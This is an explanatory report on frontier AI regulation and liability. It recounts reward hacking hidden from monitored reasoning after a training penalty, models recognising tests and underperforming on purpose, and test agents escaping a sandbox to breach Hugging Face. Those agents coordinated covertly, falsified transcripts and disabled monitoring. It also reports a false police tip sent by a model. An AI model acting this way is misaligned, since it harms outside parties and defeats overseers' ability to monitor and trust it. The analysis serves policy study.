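The August report went further into misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that depart from what the developer intended. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic supports its assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026) by arguing that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, and that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

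An invented calculation shows how such claims work together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10 per cent chance that such a model could do serious harm covertly, and a 40 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of a catastrophe is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002,

or one in 500.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. In the calculation, they relied mostly on the 10 per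 cent.

The chance that a misaligned model could do serious harm covertly is the number most likely to change with the next model. If it rises to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, the chance of a catastrophe becomes 1.6 per cent. If the estimate of misalignment should also have been 20 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe becomes 6.4 per cent. A developer could rate the risk "low" in August using a method that would give the wrong answer a year later.

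Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since the previous report, so the company was both setting the threshold and deciding whether its models had reached it.

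No law required these reviews to meet any particular standard. They still revealed a miscounted survey answer, weak monitoring and a possibly missed threshold, none of which an inspector would have found by checking only that the company had published a report.

### How a penalty spoiled a warning sign

Much of a developer's monitoring depends on reading what its models write. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of cheating. Cheating here usually means reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might edit the test so that the broken program passes.

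In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

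Suppose a sample from the start of the run contained 100 hacks and a sample of the same size from the end contained 126. About 11 of the hacks in the first sample and 46 in the second would have been silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement, even though there were more hacks.

Training favours whatever raises the score, so when mentioning a shortcut lowers it, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for large runs.

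Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident as an example of why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. But Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

The same problem can affect any process rule that relies on a warning sign. Suppose a framework commits a developer to search its models' reasoning for cheating and to act if more than 5 per cent of tasks contain it. Penalising such reasoning in training would bring the figure below 5 per cent, and the developer could honestly report that its model had passed, even if the model still cheated. A law that required developers to reduce warnings would make the problem worse. An inspector would need to ask whether training had ever rewarded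 or penalised the text the monitor reads.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal safety tests can change a developer's decision to release a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

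A lawsuit could not have prevented that release, because nobody outside the company had yet used the model, and a compute threshold would not have helped either. The release was stopped because the tests came early enough and someone with authority treated a bad result as a reason to stop.

However, OpenAI set these standards itself. A competitor with a lower pass mark could have released a model with the same results and met its legal duties, provided it followed its own framework and described the results honestly. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that goes beyond its instructions, because business customers do not want one. A framework faces a harder test when customers would like a model that poses a risk mainly to other people.

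### Promises that a developer can rewrite

A law that makes a company follow its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute about this between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

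A company can keep ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put cautious ones in the framework that the law requires it to follow. California limits this slightly. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so critics can see when a promise has been removed.

The developer also chooses which dangers to consider, within limits the law sets. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk around a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives thousands of patients the wrong drug dose and kills 60 of them in separate households would fall outside that definition, as would the lender's unequal approvals.

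### Capabilities that the tests miss

A developer can test only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. One example is chain-of-thought control, a model's ability to shape its own written reasoning on request. A model that is good at this might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at it than any current model, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model. Google could have run every available test without learning about the ability.

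Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in testing. Suppose a model tries to get round a restriction once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. If users then give the model 10 million tasks a month, it will make about 100 attempts in that time.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its August report, along with the possibilities that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Google's report has a section on deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests. If a model underperforms on purpose, more of the same testing adds little, so testers have to look for other evidence, such as whether extra training on the task suddenly raises its score.

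These problems limit what Illinois's auditors will be able to establish. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly. Judging whether those tests measure the danger is a scientific matter, and the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is not ready for it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standard claims that an outsider could verify. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" and would start by making the evidence public.

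Audits could still be useful in the meantime. METR found the miscounted survey answer by ordinary checking, and an auditor with access to internal records could compare the public and private versions of a risk report. But people could mistake a clean audit of the paperwork for a finding that the model is safe.

### Models that never leave the company

California requires a company to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model, so the requirement doesn't cover a model that stays on the company's own computers. According to Axios, Anthropic did not plan to release a model it calls "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model.

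A company's internal use of a model can be riskier than a public release. A model that writes code inside a laboratory may have access to the systems that train its successors and to the software that monitors it. Fewer people are also watching. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies took part voluntarily.

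SB 53 closes part of this gap. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. But the law lets the developer decide how strong its commitments are. If Calvin is right that Anthropic's compliance framework commits the company to nothing on internal use, California has little to enforce there. Anthropic's August report did cover Model 2, so the company's voluntary policy gave the public information that the release duty would not have produced.

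OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra leaves a similar question open, because deciding not to release a model does not by itself stop employees from using it.

### Would fixed rules age faster?

Developers respond to these criticisms by saying that the field changes quickly. Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. A law listing required tests in 2024 could not have included a benchmark for chain-of-thought control, and it might have kept companies running outdated tests. A developer that wanted to replace an easy test with a harder one might have needed permission. The EU's unchanged compute threshold suggests that the worry about outdated rules is reasonable.

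In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that frontier AI regulation begin with broad principles and become more specific over time.

Their recommendation comes with conditions that the developers' argument leaves out. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they want regulators and outside experts to oversee closely how companies apply the principles. They also think a regulator is better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules in advance. The American state laws give developers flexibility but give regulators little role in judging whether their practices are adequate. California can punish a developer for breaking its own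 framework or misleading the public about it, but cannot reject a framework because its thresholds are too high. New York's amended law provides for rulemaking authority, so the state could impose stricter requirements without a new statute.

The risk that tests become outdated is a strong argument against writing particular tests and scores into a statute. It is a much weaker argument against letting an official reject a developer's pass mark, because the official could assess each new model with the tests available at the time. The regulator would need staff who understand the tests, and Schuett and colleagues regard building that expertise as urgent.

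## Incidents and lawsuits at the frontier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Four months later, California sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair business practices laws that long predate the state's frontier AI law. The damage so far is modest, and the state is mainly worried about the harm a similar failure could do next time, a risk that liability law handles badly.

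### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a software flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

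Some of the tasks may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

The agents could talk to one another because they all installed software through the same internal service, where they discovered they could leave notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.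 About 700 agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to work out the flags without hacking the target, but they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) had described the agents as looking for the test's solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that is trying to find out how the test is scored.

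One agent reasoned that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and investigators depend on these records.

METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes every important redaction. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The number of participants is probably accurate because it comes from the message records, but the finding about motive depends more on interpretation.

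OpenAI's technical report shows how much warning the company had.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
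| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity on its own network and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance when they dealt with the July outage.

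### What California has to prove

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he considers unsafe.

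OpenAI had apparently not filed an answer in court by early December. Its spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

A public nuisance in California is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The closest successful precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead in older houses because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That lead was already in a great many houses, whereas the Hugging Face attack harmed one company and the holders of a few accounts elsewhere, so the state has to argue that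 the danger itself is the nuisance. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state points to power grids, hospitals and banks as possible victims. A judge could find that too speculative. Courts have been wary of stretching nuisance law before, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

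An order to stop a nuisance also requires a continuing danger. OpenAI can say that it has rebuilt its test environment, but the state can point to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

The unfair competition claim looks easier to prove. The law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and to show that a practice was fraudulent, the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, whether or not anyone lost money. The state can compare the promise of constant oversight with the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI could answer that its staff were watching and made a poor judgement.

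Penalties under this law are at most $2,500 a violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted one for each of 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million Californian customers who saw a misleading statement. Neither sum measures how dangerous the tests were, and the penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face.

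The lawsuit may be most useful for getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more in discovery, as one did with UnitedHealth.

### Reporting deadlines that start too late

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the 15-day reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the public.

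The exclusion may be narrower than that. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to agents falsifying their own transcripts, though it would still have to show the higher risk.

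New York's RAISE Act will cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline matters if people are in danger, although California already requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It matters less when the developer is slow to notice. If a company takes 55 days to discover an incident, the state hears of it after 58 days under New York's deadline and after 70 under California's 15-day deadline.

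A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long it can take to discover an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a police website on unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The tip took about two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Neither state's deadline would have helped, because nobody was hurt and the tip was far from a catastrophe.

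| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Hugging Face attack | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable, since the amended law closely follows California's |
| Philadelphia tip | Not reportable | Not reportable |

In July, the definition of an incident would have mattered more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. If the law had required a report whenever agents escaped their sandbox, counting from the alert of 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A report alone would not have stopped the agents, but somebody outside the company could have asked why the test was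 still running.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to such a rule. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a research model that never went on sale.

A wider reporting duty would bring in many trivial reports, and early reports can contain little information about causes. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

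### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when the threat of lawsuits controls a risk better than rules imposed in advance. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It reduces average accident losses by $2 million a year, so a company that expects to pay for its accidents will take the precaution even if no regulator requires it.

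Shavell compared liability and regulation as ways to control a risky activity by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two factors often favour regulation.

Frontier developers know far more than regulators about their own models. OpenAI had the logs, the transcripts and the alerts, and California was still asking for them in November. But the case for liability depends on the company using what it knows. Staff at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June, and the people who could have acted on it did not understand what it meant. Nobody has good knowledge of the worst risks. METR and Anthropic both judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low but disagreed about why, so a developer setting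 its precautions by expected damages would be guessing. The knowledge advantage Shavell attributed to companies is real for ordinary failures but much smaller for catastrophic ones.

Liability costs less to run than inspection when thousands of firms each pose a small risk, because courts spend money only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors have to visit every firm. Frontier AI is the opposite case, with a few developers that each pose a large risk. If supervising each of ten developers cost $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million, which is small beside what these companies spend on training. METR's investigation took three researchers on site and about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and it produced a detailed public account within seven weeks of the attack, while a lawsuit over the same facts could take years.

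Whether victims sue depends on whether they can tell who harmed them. Shavell listed harms that are spread thinly over many people, appear long afterwards or are hard to trace, and the mistaken coverage denials at UnitedHealth had some of these features. Hugging Face could identify who harmed it more easily than most victims can, because it caught the intruders itself and OpenAI then owned up. OpenAI later found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, which might never have known if OpenAI hadn't told them. In July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed a containment failure.

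A victim may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined its programme for trusted security users, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised the collaboration. State officials have partly filled that gap. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena in August, before California sued. Criminal law is harder to apply. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

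Developers expect to pay less for the harm they cause when victims are less likely to sue. If only half of the victims of a failure trace it to the developer, the developer expects to pay for half of the damage and will spend too little on preventing it.

### Harm larger than the company

Shavell's remaining condition, ability to pay, raises the most serious problem for frontier AI. A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof, and liability does not deter it adequately.

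Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

If the developer is worth $20 billion, a court can take no more than that, so the most it can expect to lose is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million.

A safeguard that costs $500 million and removes the risk entirely is worth $1 billion to society, but the developer would lose $300 million by buying it.

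The shortfall also distorts which precautions the company chooses, as three examples show.

| Precaution | Expected saving to society | Expected saving to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of disaster, to 0.5% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Limits the harm to $30 billion | $700 million | Nothing |
| Limits the harm to $10 billion | $900 million | $100 million |

Limiting the harm to $30 billion would not benefit the company financially because it would be bankrupt either way. Frontier safety depends heavily on measures that limit harm, such as shutting down a runaway test quickly or stopping stolen credentials from spreading, and liability gives a financially weak company little reason to pay for them.

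The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so they might be able to pay for a $100 billion accident. But a company worth $500 billion could pay only 5 per cent of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Capable start-ups also lack the means to pay for large accidents, and no developer would have to pay if the harm were so great that no court was left to hear the case.

Even these figures overstate what the company could pay in damages, because its value rests mostly on expected future profits. After a disaster, customers and investors leave, and there is much less money to collect.

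### What families can recover from Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, shows how quickly that value can disappear. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer won its platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3 per cent of its earlier billion-dollar valuation. If the $20 billion developer in the example lost value in the same proportion, its expected liability would be about $6 million instead of $200 million.

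The best-known claims had been settled before the bankruptcy. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the company and Google had agreed to settle her case and other families' cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. The agreement did not cover lawsuits by states, such as the one Kentucky filed that month.

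A family that has already received its settlement can probably keep the money. One that has not been paid, or that sues now, has to claim alongside the company's other creditors. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company, and the buyer of its assets usually takes them free of old claims. Lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy itself. People with injury claims generally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose $12 million of the $32 million goes to lenders and costs, and the remaining claims add up to $100 million. Each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family owed $5 million would receive $1 million. States can usually continue suits to enforce consumer law, but they cannot collect money ahead of everyone else.

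Insurance or a co-defendant could leave victims better off than this. Character.AI may have had liability insurance, which can pay victims separately. The families had also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in 2024 in a deal that The Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. A federal judge had refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims against Google. A solvent co-defendant can matter more to a victim than the company that ran the chatbot, but future victims of a small developer cannot count on having one.

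### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes ways around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He reasons that courts cannot collect damages for the worst disasters but can for smaller accidents caused by the same carelessness. He would therefore make developers pay extra damages in the smaller cases to cover the catastrophic risk they took, which he calls the uninsurable risk.

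The developer in the earlier example escapes $800 million of its $1 billion expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident. To make up the missing amount on average, a court that sees the small accident would have to add

$800 million ÷ 0.20 = $4 billion.

The company can afford $4 billion, and it now has a reason to buy the $500 million safeguard before anything happens. The July attack is the sort of case Weil has in mind, one that did limited damage but revealed a much greater danger.

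The proposal is weaker when small accidents are rare. If the small accident has only a 2 per cent chance of happening, the award rises to $40 billion, twice what the company is worth. The method therefore depends on dangerous systems causing minor accidents fairly often before they cause a major one. If a model causes no harm before a catastrophe, a court has no earlier case in which to award damages.

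The size of the award also depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure. If a jury put it at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall from $4 billion to $400 million. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case. Weil's defenders can reply that the present method sets this cost at zero, which is very likely a worse estimate.

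American law would have to change too. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A $4 billion award for a $10 million accident would be 400 times the compensation. Weil argues for an exception because the extra sum reflects a calculable risk to other people and isn't a punishment for bad character. The Court might well reject that argument, since it has been reluctant to let juries punish a company for harm to people outside the case.

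He also favours strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, as the law already applies to blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would help in a case like Hugging Face's, since OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care and that its precautions failed because of a flaw nobody knew about. Critics answer that much AI harm also depends on users' choices, so developers might have to pay for conduct they could not control.

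Compulsory insurance influences developers before any accident happens. Weil's proposal would require them to hold liability cover, and the required amount would rise with the dangerous abilities of their systems. In the example, full cover for the 1 per cent risk would cost at least $1 billion, so the developer would save money by spending $500 million to remove the risk. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's tests and sandboxes, as fire insurers inspect buildings.

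Insurers set prices from past losses, though, and there have been no catastrophic AI losses. They may refuse to offer as much cover as the law requires, in which case the insurance rule would in effect ban development by all but the richest companies. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature ought to decide it openly. If the requirement is set low enough for insurers to accept, the largest harms remain uncovered. The US has accepted this compromise for nuclear power since 1957. Plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps what they owe.

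The two proposals are also hard to combine. California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, because they hold that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. A developer there would have to pay Weil's $4 billion out of its own assets, and a start-up that had spent its money on training would not have enough.

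## Combining the three kinds of rule: a worked model

Weil's proposals would make companies pay in advance for the harm they might cause. A regulator can also inspect the AI system itself, but inspections cost money, so it has to decide when one is worthwhile. Gillis and colleagues, who separated the timing of a rule from the timing of the check, work through this choice in a small numerical example. The figures here come from their December 2024 draft, which they published in 2025 as a chapter of the book *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*.

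### One lender and an uncertain economy

A lender chooses one of three rules for granting loans. The risky rule lends to many people, the conservative rule lends only to very safe borrowers, and the imprecise rule adds errors that help nobody. The economy then turns out strong or weak. The regulator wants people to get credit in a strong economy but worries about borrowers who cannot repay in a weak one.

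| Lending rule | Lender's profit, strong economy | Lender's profit, weak economy | Regulator's score, strong economy | Regulator's score, weak economy | Visible result, strong / weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bad / bad |

Before choosing, the lender studies its training data, which give an imperfect clue about the economy.

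| Signs in the training data | Economy that follows | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 1/2 |
| Good | Weak | 1/4 |
| Bad | Weak | 1/4 |

When the signs are good, the economy turns out strong two times in three. The risky rule then gives the regulator an average of ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−1) = 3, against 2 for the conservative rule, and it also earns the lender more. When the signs are bad, the lender still prefers the risky rule (2 against 1), but it gives the regulator −1 instead of 2. The lender and the regulator disagree only when the signs are bad, which happens one time in four, and a good regulation would change the lender's choice only then.

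### Five ways to regulate the lender

The letter *c* stands for the cost of an inspection.

| Regime | Lender's choice | Regulator's score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on using the signs | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for a bad result | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before launch | Risky on good signs, conservative on bad | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
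| Inspection only after a bad result | Risky on good signs, conservative on bad | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The input rule achieves nothing because a lender that cannot tell good signs from bad still expects more profit from the risky rule. This result depends heavily on the set-up, since the only input the regulator can remove is one it wants the lender to use.

The heavy penalty cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the result is bad. When the signs are good, the lender now earns an average of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × (−6) = 2 with the risky rule and 3 with the conservative rule, so it chooses the conservative rule even when the regulator would like it to lend freely. The regulator's score is the same as with no rule, because the gain from fewer bad loans in a weak economy offsets the credit that people lose in a strong one.

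If the regulator inspects the model before launch, it can allow the risky rule only when the signs are good. The regulator's average score is then ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, so the inspection is worthwhile if it lowers that score by less than 0.75.

The regulator can also wait and inspect only if the economy is weak and the lender used the risky rule. It cuts the profit to −6 only if the lender had seen bad signs. A lender that ignored bad signs would be caught every time, so a lender that sees them chooses the conservative rule. A lender that saw good signs and was unlucky keeps its profit of 2, because the inspector finds that its choice was reasonable. The regulator pays for an inspection only in the unlucky case, which happens a quarter of the time. Inspecting is now worthwhile at any cost below 3.

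The regulator does not need to inspect every bad result. If it inspects a share *p* of them, a lender that ignores bad signs expects a profit of 2 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p*, or 2 − 8*p*. This is less than the conservative rule's profit of 1 once *p* exceeds one-eighth.

But the regulator does have to carry out the inspections, even though each one in the example clears the lender because the threat has already worked. An agency short of money would be tempted to stop, and lenders would eventually notice. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits in advance. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows how far a real agency can fall short of such a commitment.

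### Why a lighter penalty works, and when it fails

Suppose the penalty for a bad result takes away the lender's profit, leaving 0 instead of −6. With good signs, the risky rule earns an average of ⅔ × 6 = 4, more than the conservative rule's 3. With bad signs, the risky rule earns 0, less than the conservative rule's 1. The lender makes the regulator's preferred choice in both cases, and the regulator scores 2.75 without paying for inspection. The lender's average profit is 3.25, lower than under inspection, because it sometimes pays a penalty for bad luck.

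Any penalty that leaves the lender with between −3 and 1 has the same effect. To choose one, the regulator has to know the lender's profits fairly well.

The lighter penalty depends on bad signs making a weak economy certain. Gillis and colleagues warn that it can fail if the economy might still turn out strong and the lender's losses are capped. Suppose the economy has a 40 per cent chance of being strong after bad signs. The regulator still prefers the conservative rule, which gives it 2 rather than 1.4. But the lender now expects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the risky rule and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from the conservative one, so it chooses the risky rule. To prevent this, a penalty would have to leave the lender with a loss of more than a third of a unit in a weak economy. If the lender is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot lose more than its profit, no penalty is large enough.

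Waiting to inspect also fails, because it relies on the same capped penalty. An inspection before launch still works, since the regulator can refuse the risky rule. That is the main argument for paying the full cost *c* when a quarter of it would otherwise be enough.

Collecting money in advance also gets around the cap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of companies racing to build highly capable AI, proposes that the leading company hand capital to an independent custodian before it deploys its system. The company would lose the money for a breach such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification, so the penalty would not have to wait for a disaster. In the altered example, a deposit of one unit would be enough to make the lender choose the conservative rule, because after bad signs it would earn 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from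 the risky one.

### What the inspector examines

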